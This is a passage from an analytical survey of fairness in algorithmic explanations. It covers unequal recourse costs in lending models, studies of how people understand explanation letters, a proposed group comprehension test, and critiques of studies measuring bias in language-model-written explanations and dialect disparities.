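They apply this to support vector machines, which separate approvals from refusals with as wide a margin as possible. Training adds a penalty for the gap between groups in refused people's average distance from approval. Since each new boundary changes who is refused, the method recalculates the averages and trains again. For models whose formula is hidden, they estimate the distances with LIME and retrain with less weight on refused people who are far from approval, which tends to move the boundary towards them.

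The table shows how much the gap shrank, first for the people in the training data and then for new people.

| Dataset, and the groups | Linear model | Polynomial model |
|---|---|---|
| German loans, by sex | 80% / 0% | 91% / 23% |
| Credit card default, by marital status | 52% / 29% | 51% / 50% |
| Reoffending, by sex | 84% / 16% | 99% / 23% |
| Financial distress, by age | 90% / 9% | 100% / 55% |

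Accuracy fell by no more than about 1%. But much of the improvement did not carry over to new people, the ones a bank will write to. The averages are also uncertain, because three of the datasets had test sets of only about 200 people, including those the model approved. With hidden models, the gap sometimes shrank far more for new people than in training (in one case by 99%, compared with 41% in training), which suggests that chance played a part.

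### What an action causes

Distance does not account for how changing one feature can change others. Suppose a lender's score adds one point for each unit of training and one for each unit of income, and a man and a woman are each 2 points short. The man's employer raises his income by one unit for each unit of training he completes, but the woman's employer does not. Through training alone, he needs one unit to make up the 2 points and she needs two.

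| | Training completed | Resulting rise in income | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Woman | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If each unit of training raises income by $\beta$ units, a person who is 2 points short needs $2/(1+\beta)$ units of training. The man needs 1 unit and the woman needs 2, even though they are the same distance from approval. They could both receive a letter truthfully saying that they would have passed with one more unit of training and one more of income. The man's extra training would also bring him the extra income, but the woman would have to raise her income separately.

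von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, replaced distance with the cost of the cheapest action that leads to approval once its consequences are included. They define unfairness at two levels:

- For groups, it is the largest difference between any two groups' average costs.
- For individuals, it is the largest amount by which anyone's cost would have differed had that person belonged to another group.

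If employers reward training for men but not for women, the woman above would have needed 1 unit as a man instead of 2. The lender's recourse is then unfair to her by 1 unit, even though its score does not use sex.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that equal group averages do not ensure fairness to individuals, because advantages and disadvantages can cancel out within a group. Even when decisions are counterfactually fair, refused people in one group may have to change more than those in another to be approved. In their example, people get a credit card if their income is above a cut-off. Average income equals the cut-off in both groups, but incomes are spread twice as widely in one. Half of each group gets a card, and changing someone's group never changes the decision. But if incomes follow bell curves, refused people in the less varied group are on average 0.8 of that group's standard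 deviation below the cut-off, and those in the other group are twice as far below it.

They also propose guaranteeing individual fairness by using only features that group membership does not influence, which works if the available actions and their costs are also independent of the group. On simulated data with linear rules, this restriction reduced accuracy from 86–90% to about 66%. A model that also used the background factors behind the excluded features kept its accuracy, but only because the simulation supplied the true values of those factors, which a bank would have to infer. Gupta and colleagues' method lost almost no accuracy on data with nonlinear rules, but its accuracy on the linear data was only about 67%, so it can reduce accuracy much more than the original tests suggested.

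### Looking past the average

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, object that an average can depend on one unusual person. Their framework, FACTS, compares the whole distribution of costs. Applied to the three men and three women above, its definitions disagree about who is worse off:

| What should be equal | Men | Women | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
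| Average cost | £5,000 | £6,000 | Women |
| Share who can get a loan for £3,000 or less | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Men |
| Share who can get a loan for £6,000 or less | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Women |
| Cost at which two-thirds can get a loan | £5,000 | £3,000 | Men |
| Share who can get a loan at any cost | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Neither |

An auditor has to decide which increases in income are realistic before she can say which sex the bank treats worse.

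FACTS can also assess how one action affects a whole group, such as a training course that a company offers to all its staff. In one example, employees of two races face the same costs when assessed individually, but the course would lead to promotion for two-thirds of one group and nobody in the other. This comparison doesn't require the auditor to assign a cost to the course.

The method searches the data for common subgroups, such as married clerical workers, and for combinations of features that are common among people with the favourable outcome. It then tries each suitable combination on the men and women in each subgroup and ranks the subgroups by unfairness.

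On the income data, the results depended heavily on the definition of fairness. One top-ranked subgroup consisted of white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and did not live in a family. Getting married would have changed the prediction for 70.49% of the women, while no change would have worked for as many as 70% of the men. Under a definition that required a 70% success rate, the unfairness score was therefore infinite. But the success rates differed by only 11 percentage points, and a comparison of average costs found no unfairness. Someone also has to check the list of actions, since few people would consider marriage acceptable advice.

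*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a graph of feasible changes. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) compares groups' opportunities to reach each outcome.

Burden also leaves out everyone the bank approves, so refusing more people can reduce it. Suppose the three refused women were among ten who applied. Under a new rule, the bank refuses three more, each of whom would need £2,000 more income to be approved. The women's burden falls from £6,000 to £4,000, below the men's, although no woman is better off and three are worse off.

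Barrainkua and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the average cost by the refusal rate. In this example, their measure rises from £6,000 × 0.3 = £1,800 per applicant to £4,000 × 0.6 = £2,400. They also propose a version called social burden, which counts only people who deserved approval, such as applicants who would have repaid. It is the average cost to those wrongly refused, multiplied by the share of deserving people who are refused. The burden on these people seems the more serious complaint, since they have to change their lives to make up for the model's mistake. Their training method, MISOB, aims to reduce the highest social burden of any group without using protected attributes. They report that it lowered social burden for all groups in real datasets without reducing overall accuracy.

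### How should cost be measured?

All these comparisons, except those that ignore cost, require a way to weigh different kinds of changes against each other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' case study of the income data shows how much the results can depend on that method. They found an average cost gap of 33.32 between the two groups that differed most. The largest individual gap was 61.53, for an older woman from outside the US who worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her lowest-cost route to a high-income prediction was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been an American man of the same age group, the lowest-cost route would have been to attend professional school and work for a private employer, at a cost of 5.5.

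The woman's cost is the 67 extra hours of work a week, while education is measured in levels, so one extra hour seems to count as much as a whole level of education. The advice to her is absurd, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much harder her route is.

Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles, which removes the problem of units. But this measure still treats a rise of 20 percentiles in income as no harder than the same rise in savings, unless an expert adjusts the weights. It also doesn't reflect that a pay rise may be harder to get for someone who cares for children. FACTS can avoid estimating difficulty by counting how many people an action helps, but it then treats an easy action and a ruinous one alike. An auditor could report several measures and rely most on gaps that appear under all of them.

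### Who should equalise the cost?

The explanation method can at least avoid adding to the burden. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared three ways of generating counterfactuals on five datasets. One picks the most similar approved person in the data, another starts from such a person and changes features one at a time, and the third searches freely for the best compromise among several goals. The free search produced almost no gap between groups in the distance to the counterfactual. Picking an existing person produced the largest burdens for disadvantaged groups, probably because a group with few approved members in the data has fewer nearby examples to choose from.

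The evidence is limited because the researchers tested at most 50 refused people per group and counted any gap in favour of the disadvantaged group as zero. They conclude that the type of model matters little, but they used only five datasets and the p-value for distance was 0.058, so their tests could easily have missed an effect.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the explainer cannot do more than this. A bank could choose its advice so that men and women face the same average effort, but only by giving some people advice that is harder to follow than necessary. Those people could still take the easier route if they found it. To make the easiest routes take the same effort for both groups, the bank must change its decision rule.

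Standard methods for making decisions fairer may not be enough to close the gap in distance between groups. Cavus and Yardimci found that giving some training records more weight made approval rates more equal in most cases, but raised the average of that gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, both small on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating or dropping records near the boundary worked better on some measures, but on the income data it made deserving women 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely as deserving men to get the favourable prediction.

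Critics object that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged groups. Gupta and colleagues reply that the critics assume the original standard was right. This is a good reply if the bank demands more than it needs to predict repayment, or relies on a record that underrates one group. It is weaker if the score is accurate, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank.

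Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) offer a different defence in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*. They argue that effort can itself be a reason to admit someone, and that schools should judge it against the effort of people in similar circumstances. In their example, Anne and Dawn both miss the cut-off for a school's gifted programme, Anne narrowly and Dawn by a lot, probably because of their families' circumstances. Both then improve greatly. Anne gets in on her next attempt, but Dawn fails three more times. The argument suits a programme meant to develop talent better than it suits a loan, where the bank needs to know whether the applicant can repay now.

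Sometimes costs differ between groups because of something outside the decision. If employers reward only men's training, the lender can compensate for the difference but not remove it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore consider changes to society, such as subsidies. In the credit card example, no income cut-off makes the costs equal unless it approves everyone or no one. But a government could give 1.5 units of income to each member of the more varied group who is more than 1.5 units below the cut-off. None of them would reach the cut-off as a result, but under the bell-curve assumption the gap in average cost would fall from 0.80 to about 0.12. Taxpayers would pay for the subsidy, rather than the bank or its applicants.

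### Will the advice still work?

A woman who spends a year following the bank's advice may find that it no longer applies, or that she has also changed something the letter did not mention. Ustun and colleagues suggest that the letter list the other features that must stay the same, or recommend slightly more than the minimum change. Advice can also fail because of competition. In Bell and colleagues' simulations, applicants compete for a fixed number of places, so someone can follow the advice exactly and still miss out because others have raised the cut-off. Disadvantaged applicants in these simulations put in more total effort for each success.

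The bank may also replace its model. Robust recourse is advice that should still work after such a change, usually because it requires applicants to do more. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether this extra effort is greater for some groups than others. They based the advice on a model trained on half of each dataset, trained replacement models on the other half, and checked how often people who followed the advice would succeed with the replacement models. The study covered 39 datasets and 7,020 runs.

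On most datasets, settings whose advice stayed valid more often also had larger gaps between groups in average cost multiplied by refusal rate. Ganesh and colleagues explain this by showing that advice is most reliable where approved people greatly outnumber refused ones in the data. Those regions usually reflect how the majority lives, so people from other groups have to change more to reach them. Some methods kept making advice more demanding after it had become as reliable as it could be. The correlations are also across different methods and types of model, so the advice's reliability may not account for all of the gap.

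They propose that the bank share the work. Several models often predict about equally well, and the bank can choose one that honours its earlier advice. If a randomly chosen good model would approve the woman with probability $p$, and the bank trains $k$ such models independently, the chance that at least one approves her is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$ and three models, this probability is 87.5%. With $p = 0.05$ it is only 14%, so the method mostly helps people who are close to approval. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models increased the share of advice that worked without requiring anyone to do more.

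This guarantee covers only one person at a time, but the bank needs one model for everybody. If half of the candidate models approve only her and the other half approve only another applicant who followed his letter, the bank must break its promise to one of them. Choosing a model that approves her also doesn't help her at other banks, where more demanding advice might have helped. A bank could avoid the conflict by promising to honour its letters for a fixed period, whatever the new model predicts, and accepting the losses on any loans that aren't repaid.

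## When is an explanation transparent to the person who receives it?

A refused applicant can follow the bank's advice or challenge its decision only if she understands the letter. The explanation's transparency to her depends on disclosure (what it reveals about the decision) and comprehension (what she understands from it). A bank that prints its whole formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt with a pass mark of 54, has disclosed everything. But an applicant who struggles with formulas may learn less from it than from one sentence saying that £15,000 more income would have got her the loan. Fidelity and most other measures of explanation quality cover only disclosure.

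### Informational justice

Workplace psychologists began studying the recipient's view of explanations in the 1980s. Bies and Moag (1986) argued that people judge both the procedure and how the decision-maker treats them during it. Greenberg (1993) divided this treatment into respect and information. Colquitt (2001) published a scale for the information part, known as informational justice. People rate whether the decision-maker was candid, explained the procedures thoroughly, gave reasonable explanations, shared details in good time, and tailored the explanation to individual needs.

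*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) adapts the scale to software. It keeps the items on thorough, reasonable and tailored explanations, and adds items on whether people understand how the system reached the decision and whether they have enough information to judge if the procedure is fair. The adapted scale has no item on candour, which is a real omission, although people who believe a false letter would probably rate it as candid too.

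In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) tested which explanations make people feel adequately informed. Each of the 397 participants read about a lender refusing home loans to two people. One group learned only that the lender had refused the loan and had said so promptly. The other groups got progressively more information, and everyone rated the system from 1 to 5.

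| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the factors used, with the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

The list of factors alone made no significant difference to informational fairness, but the ranking and the counterfactuals each did. No single addition significantly raised trust. The first comparison changes two things, because only people in the lower three rows learned that a machine had made the decision. The last column counts anyone who skipped the question as satisfied.

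These ratings record whether people feel informed, and the participants' comments show that this can differ from being informed. One participant found it odd that the loan's length ranked low in importance, although changing it would have secured the loan. Both statements can be true, because the ranking described the model's behaviour across all applicants and the counterfactual described a single case. The participant had all the information but still saw a contradiction. Another could not tell whether being married helped or hurt the applicant, because a ranking by importance does not disclose the direction of an effect.

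People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly also felt better informed. The same explanation may therefore serve some readers better than others. But both measures are self-ratings, so the link could also reflect confidence.

The study cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved, because Schoeffer and colleagues checked their model for obvious problems but did not measure its fairness. Many participants were reassured to learn that gender was the least important factor, although a low rank does not guarantee equal outcomes. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with an untrustworthy model, where fuller explanations would ideally make people feel better informed and trust the model less.

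### Explanations of a biased model

An earlier experiment did use a model with a known bias. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with race as an input. They trained a second version on data they had processed to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero would mean no effect.

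They recruited 160 people in the US and assigned each of them to one model and one style of explanation:

- **Influence**: plus and minus signs show how much weight the model gives each feature.
- **Demographic**: percentages show how often people with each characteristic in the training data had the predicted outcome.
- **Sensitivity**: a counterfactual lists the changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction.
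- **Case**: the explanation gives the share of identical past defendants who had the predicted outcome, or describes the most similar one.

The first two styles are global and the other two are local. Each participant rated the fairness of the software's method for six predictions, on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

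Participants rated the original model as less fair than the processed one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than other predictions. Local explanations, especially the sensitivity style, made the difference between the two kinds of prediction clearer, so explanations can help people notice bias.

Some participants may have given low ratings because the evidence was weak rather than because race played a role. All the predictions that depended on race were close calls, in which the original model's average confidence was only 52%. One participant who saw the demographic style complained that the percentages were too low and the case could go either way.

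Real defendants would also rarely receive such a revealing explanation. Changing race reversed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 people in the test data, but for a third of the cases in the experiment. A defendant who got a sensitivity explanation of his own case would usually not learn that the model used race, even though it did so for everyone.

The ratings also depended on people's prior beliefs. About a third of participants considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. A sensitivity explanation that named race lowered the ratings only among people who objected to using race. Someone can therefore understand that a model uses race and still call it fair, so a fairness rating is a poor measure of comprehension. Global explanations tended to raise the ratings further among people who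 already trusted machine learning, which might make a biased model look better to the people least inclined to question it.

Dodge and colleagues found that participants' own race and gender had no significant effect on their ratings. This is weak evidence that the explanations served every group equally well, because about 79% of participants were white. That left an average of four people of other races for each combination of model and explanation style.

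### What do people need to understand an explanation for?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", which includes influencing the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them, and holding decision-makers to account. Such self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and in which others have power over them. The interest in self-advocacy supports a right only if it is weighty and under threat, explanations would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden is tolerable.

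The information a person needs depends on how she will use the explanation. To contest a decision, she needs to know the rule and the reasons for it. To plan ahead, she needs to know what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. Vredenburgh distinguishes knowing these causes from knowing a counterfactual about the model. A letter might truthfully tell the woman that moving to another postcode would have secured the loan, but moving may not help her repay it.

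The case of Kyle Behm, which she discusses, as do Huang and Grote, shows how the same disclosure can help one person and not another. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants who learned only their score would not have known they had grounds to complain.

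A right to explanations that are both true and intelligible could be very expensive. A simple explanation may omit something important, and a full one may be usable only by experts and people who can afford to hire them. Tailoring every explanation to its reader would cost decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people apply those rules.

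Two of her examples suggest when each part is enough. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once the general method became public, people could correct these mistakes without learning how the system had handled their own case. In Indiana, by contrast, an automated welfare system sent notices that said only "failure to cooperate", without identifying the missing document or signature. Previously, people had been able to ask a caseworker what was missing.

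Vredenburgh's argument also gives a reason to care about equal understanding. When an institution distributes benefits such as jobs, she thinks no group may be better placed to understand than another, though people need not reach any fixed level of understanding. When it distributes serious harms, or things to which people are entitled, she holds that everyone must at least have a real opportunity to understand how to comply with the rules.

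Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider such explanations superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from them. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also argues that it is better to judge automated decisions by their outcomes.

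These objections are persuasive where an audit would work better. A regulator can find a difference in approval rates without any applicant understanding her letter. But an audit doesn't tell a rejected applicant what to change before she applies again. It is also hard to know how rare the exceptional cases are, because without explanations, nobody can count the wrong decisions that only an explanation would reveal. Even if the bank owes nobody an explanation, it can still be unfair to send explanations that only some groups can use.

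### Is equal understanding unmeasurable?

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard claim that no existing metric captures equal understanding, but the audit they recommend ends with a user study with people from the affected groups. The study would measure how accurately participants identify the main reason for a decision, whether they know how to contest it, and how fair they think it is. Subtracting one group's accuracy in identifying the main reason from another's gives a metric of the same form as the fidelity gap.

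The survey also says that Lünich and Keller (2024) found "dramatically different comprehension rates" among people with different educational backgrounds. If that is right, somebody has already measured comprehension by group. But the survey is not a reliable guide to such studies. It says that Dodge and colleagues examined simplified decision trees, when they actually compared four styles of explanation for a logistic regression. Researchers have at least measured comprehension in a related area. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites a study of how well non-experts understand fairness metrics.

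A narrower version of the claim is correct, because no calculation on a model and its explanations alone can show what readers understood.

### A comprehension test

Asking people for the main reason is a weak test, because they can copy it from the first line of the letter. A better one asks them to predict what would change the decision:

1. Recruit people from each group who might receive such letters, and give them a letter exactly as the bank would send it.
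2. Describe several changed versions of the application, and ask whether the bank would approve each one.
3. Run the same versions through the model, and calculate the share of correct answers in each group.
4. Put the same questions to other members of each group who have seen only the refusal.

For the woman who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000, the questions might be these:

| Changed application | Score | Would the bank approve it? |
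|---|---|---|
| Income £45,000, debts £12,000 | 54 | Yes |
| Income £30,000, debts £2,000 | 54 | Yes |
| Income £40,000, debts £10,000 | 50 | No |
| Income £50,000, debts £16,000 | 52 | No |

The last question identifies readers who remember only that £45,000 would have been enough. But if the letter contains no other information, even a reader who understands it perfectly can answer only the first question with certainty.

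Some correct answers will be lucky guesses. If a share $c$ of a group knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest guess at random, the share of correct answers is

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 2p - 1$$

If 85% of answers are correct in one group and 70% in another, an estimated 70% of the first group and 40% of the second know the answer. The gap in knowledge is therefore 30 points, twice the gap in correct answers.

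The fourth step is necessary because people know some answers without the letter, such as that a higher income helps. Suppose the letter raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 90% among people with more schooling, and from 55% to 75% among people with less. Both groups gain 20 points, so the letter has not widened the gap, but the second group is still 15 points behind. Equalising final understanding seems better than equalising gains, because what an applicant can do next depends on how much she understands in the end. The bank should also report the final level for the lowest-scoring group, since it could otherwise close the gap by lowering the other group's understanding.

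The auditor should also mark each answer twice, once against the model and once against what the explanation implies. This separates how well people understand the explanation from how well it discloses the model. Suppose the bank explains a complex model with a short decision tree that matches the model on 95% of the questions about men's applications and 75% of those about women's. Men and women both apply the tree correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tree's.

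| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Tree agrees with the model | 95% | 75% |
| Reader agrees with the tree | 90% | 90% |
| Reader agrees with the model | 86% | 70% |

The men's last figure is 0.90 × 0.95 plus 0.10 × 0.05. The second term is included because a reader who misapplies a wrong tree gets the right answer. The women understand their explanations as well as the men do, but are 16 points worse at predicting what the bank will do. They need a more accurate explanation, since clearer wording would not help them much.

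The test requires many participants. If each person answers one question, an auditor would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% correct answers in one group and 70% in the other. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how much two groups gain from the letter, she would need about 680 people in each of four sets (each group with and without the letter), assuming half the answers are correct without it. Asking each person several questions would reduce these numbers.

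### What the test would miss

A test of understanding can miss the people who understand least if they are not recruited. Participants in the study by Schoeffer and colleagues were on average under 26, and 46% were students. An online test in English would exclude many people who read English poorly or cannot easily use a website. If the auditor recruits them, they may still find the questions hard to follow. She could ask the questions in each person's preferred language and format, but leave the letter as the bank sends it. A blind applicant whose software could not read the letter would then score badly because of the letter, not the test.

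The result also depends on which questions the test includes. If they cover only income and debts, a bank that counts debt more heavily against women could score perfectly with a letter that doesn't mention sex. The test should therefore include a question about what would happen if the same application came from a man. Even then, someone may predict every decision correctly without knowing that the rule is unlawful or how to appeal, as Behm might have done without his father, so both points need separate questions.

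People may also understand an explanation without believing it. Popoola and Sheppard point out that groups with experience of discriminatory automation may reasonably distrust an accurate explanation. A paid study participant will report what the letter says, but she might ignore it at home. To find out whether applicants act on the letter, the bank would have to record how many real applicants in each group appeal or apply again, although those numbers also depend on applicants' money and time.

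Finally, the test measures how well a person understands the letter without help. Many people would ask a relative or an adviser, and some groups have easier access to advisers than others. If the bank provides a free expert, as Vredenburgh recommends, it should also test people after they have spoken to the expert.

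## Are explanations written in ordinary language equal across groups?

A bank might have a language model write its letters so that people can understand them. Text can vary in many more ways than a list of SHAP contributions. Two people refused for the same reasons might get very different letters, one with three paragraphs of advice and the other with a single curt sentence. The letters might also differ in certainty, with one stating that the applicant's debts are too high and the other that they may be. The text also might not describe how the bank reached its decision, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any decision.

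### Recommender systems

Some of the earliest work on unequal explanations concerns recommender systems, which suggest products and often give a reason. In *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs*, Fu, Xian and colleagues (2020) studied systems that search a network of users, products, brands and words from reviews, and explain each recommendation with a path through that network. For example, a shop recommends a bracelet to Luna because someone who bought the same key chain as she did also bought the bracelet, and a sweater because she already owns something from the same brand.

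Fu and colleagues wanted people to get varied reasons as well as good recommendations. They measured variety with Simpson's index, the probability that two paths picked at random are of different kinds:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of paths of kind $i$ and $N$ is the total number of paths. The score is 0 for ten paths that all rely on the brand, and 0.56 for five paths of one kind and five of another. In data from Amazon, the 95% of users who bought the least had less varied paths than the most active 5%.

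Their remedy re-ranks a system's suggestions to limit the gaps between the two groups in recommendation quality and variety of explanations. With one clothing recommendation system, a standard quality score rose from 2.79% to 3.09% for the less active users but fell from 4.20% to 3.32% for the active ones, so much of the narrowing came from worse recommendations for active users.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues cite this method as their example of diversity in fair explanations. Activity is not a protected attribute, though Fu and colleagues note that poorer customers often buy less. Variety is also a doubtful goal for explanations meant to be accurate, because if Luna has only bought one brand, the brand may be the only true reason.

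Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COFFEE*, turned to written text. Their generator learned from customer reviews, so it describes a product as a reviewer might, and does not report why the system recommended it. Men's reviews mentioned more features of a film or game than women's did, and the generator went on to write more informative text for men. The researchers accept that style may vary with the user, but not quality. They require

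$$P(Q(Y_{A \leftarrow a}) \mid u, i, a) = P(Q(Y_{A \leftarrow a'}) \mid u, i, a)$$

where $Y$ is the text about item $i$ for user $u$, $Q$ is its quality, $a$ is the user's group and $a'$ is another group. This is counterfactual fairness applied to the quality of an explanation. They measured quality by the number of distinct features mentioned, which rose with human ratings of informativeness, detail and helpfulness.

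COFFEE stores a user's gender separately from everything else the system has learned about them. It then generates text under each gender setting and penalises any difference in average quality. Designers can also make it focus on improving the worse text, which guards against closing the gap by making the better text worse. For video games, the gap between men and women fell from 1.18 features to 0.68, or to 0.08 when training also took the number of words into account. The average number of features fell slightly, from 6.53 to 6.34 and 6.27 respectively.

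Human raters compared film texts written for a user with texts written for the same user with the gender switched. The average difference in informativeness fell from 0.85 to 0.57 on a five-point scale. Some of the remaining difference may have nothing to do with gender, since people rarely give two different texts the same marks.

### The Explanation Fairness Taxonomy

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) looked for inequality in the justifications that language models write for decisions about people. The study used 80 scenarios, 20 each from hiring, medical triage, credit and criminal justice. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a cue to the person's group, usually a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) produced 400 pairs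 of explanations.

Veldanda's taxonomy has five dimensions, measured by eight metrics. The table gives the average absolute difference within a pair and its effect size, Cohen's $d$, which is that average divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Dimension | Metric | Average difference | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Number of words | 29.9 | 0.46 |
| Verbosity | Number of distinct reasons | 3.74 | 0.77 |
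| Sentiment | Positive or negative tone, from −1 to +1 | 0.364 | 0.68 |
| Epistemic hedging | Hedging density | 0.0096 | 0.81 |
| Decision-linked explanation | Faithfulness proxy | 0.126 | 0.57 |
| Lexical complexity | US school grade needed to read the text | 2.03 | 0.86 |
| Lexical complexity | Different words as a share of all words | 0.045 | 0.59 |
| Lexical complexity | Specialist terms as a share of all words | 0.011 | 0.77 |

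Hedging density counts expressions of uncertainty and gives more weight to stronger ones:

$$\text{HDS}(e) = \frac{\sum_{h} w_h \cdot \text{count}(h, e)}{|e|}$$

where $|e|$ is the number of words in explanation $e$. "Unclear" has a weight of 3, "might" 2 and "usually" 1. A 50-word letter with one "unclear" and one "might" therefore scores 5/50 = 0.1. The average difference of 0.0096 amounts to about one extra "usually" in every hundred words, although Veldanda classes the effect as large.

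For the faithfulness proxy, the model also justifies the opposite decision about the same person. A separate program turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the proxy measures how far apart they are:

$$\text{EFP} = 1 - \cos(\text{embed}(e_d), \text{embed}(e_{\neg d}))$$

A high value means the explanation changes a lot when the decision changes. Veldanda calls this a heuristic and warns that it does not establish faithfulness. The model never made the decision, so it had no reasoning of its own for the text to report.

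### Do the differences come from the group?

Every metric has a p-value below 10⁻⁶², but these p-values do not show that the person's group mattered. Veldanda tested absolute differences against zero, the same mistake as in the fidelity audit by Balagopalan and colleagues. If all $n$ differences are above zero, the test statistic is

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{3n(n+1)}{2(2n+1)}}$$

whatever the size of the differences. For 400 pairs, $z$ is 17.3 and the p-value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷. When four of eight metrics tie at this value, the correction for multiple tests doubles it to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, which is exactly the figure in the study for four of the metrics. The p-values therefore reveal little more than how many pairs of texts were not identical.

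The effect sizes have the same problem. If differences between texts were pure noise and followed a bell curve centred on zero, their absolute values would have a $d$ of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\sqrt{1-2/\pi} = 1.32$, which is larger than any value in the table.

Veldanda did not compare two names from the same group or run the same prompt twice, so the study lacks a baseline. The models picked the most likely word at each step, which reduces variation between repeated runs. But one different word near the start can alter everything that follows, so changing David to Peter might change a letter as much as changing David to Laura. If letters differed by 30 words on average between a man's name and a woman's, and by 28 between two names of the same sex, gender would account for very little of the difference.

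Signed differences are more informative because random ones tend to cancel out. Veldanda reports 25, of which four are statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and gave 1.25 more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were about half a school grade harder to read. The difference in reasons between Muslims and Christians has a p-value of 0.032, which is too high to survive a correction for 25 tests, and comes from only eight scenarios.

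Veldanda introduces the problem with a White man who gets detailed advice after a rejection and a Black woman who gets one dismissive sentence. The signed results do not show this pattern. Explanations were 2.2 words shorter for racial minorities than for White people and 3.5 words longer for people in more than one disadvantaged group, but neither difference was significant.

The models differed greatly. Word counts within a pair differed by an average of 74.0 for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for another. Qwen's larger differences may be partly an artefact. Veldanda limited responses to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and removed Qwen's preliminary reasoning before scoring. If the limit included that reasoning, a long one would have left almost no room for the explanation. Even if the differences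 are genuine, they could mean only that Qwen's answers vary more after any change to the prompt.

Veldanda also tested two instructions on Qwen and GPT-OSS. One told the model to ignore personal characteristics, and the other asked for equally detailed and respectful explanations. Both reduced the difference in the faithfulness proxy by 78 to 95%, but the explanations may have just become equally generic. Neither instruction significantly changed length, tone, hedging or vocabulary, though GPT-OSS's explanations became slightly more equal in their number of reasons. Veldanda suggests that stylistic inequality is built in during training. Random variation in wording would explain the result just as well, since an instruction to treat groups equally should not reduce it.

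### Dialect

There is better evidence that explanations vary with how a person writes. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, took 4,183 exam and logic questions in Standard American English and had a language model rewrite them in African American English. They gave both versions to seven models and compared the answers, recording the direction of any difference.

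The explanations were about equally long. Those for questions in African American English scored 4.6 to 11.2 points higher on a 100-point readability scale and contained more tentative words. They also accompanied wrong answers more often. In social science, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1%. When Zhou and colleagues asked 100 of the questions ten times each, GPT-4 averaged 88% on the original questions and 76% on the African American English versions, so the gap was not due to chance in a single run. Some of the gap may come from changes in meaning when the questions were rewritten, since translating them back gave 93.7% semantic equivalence.

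The difference in readability was larger when a model answered first and justified the answer afterwards than when it reasoned before answering. It rose from 5.0 to 9.7 points for GPT-3.5, but only from 5.0 to 5.6 for GPT-4.

In this study, telling GPT-4 to attend to readability cut the readability gap from 8.0 points to 2.7, but the accuracy gap only from 10.7 points to 9.9. An auditor who compared only style would have considered this instruction a success, although people writing in African American English still got far more wrong answers. A combination of instructions reduced the readability gap to 2.5 points and the accuracy gap to 4.8.

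### Stated reasons that leave out the group

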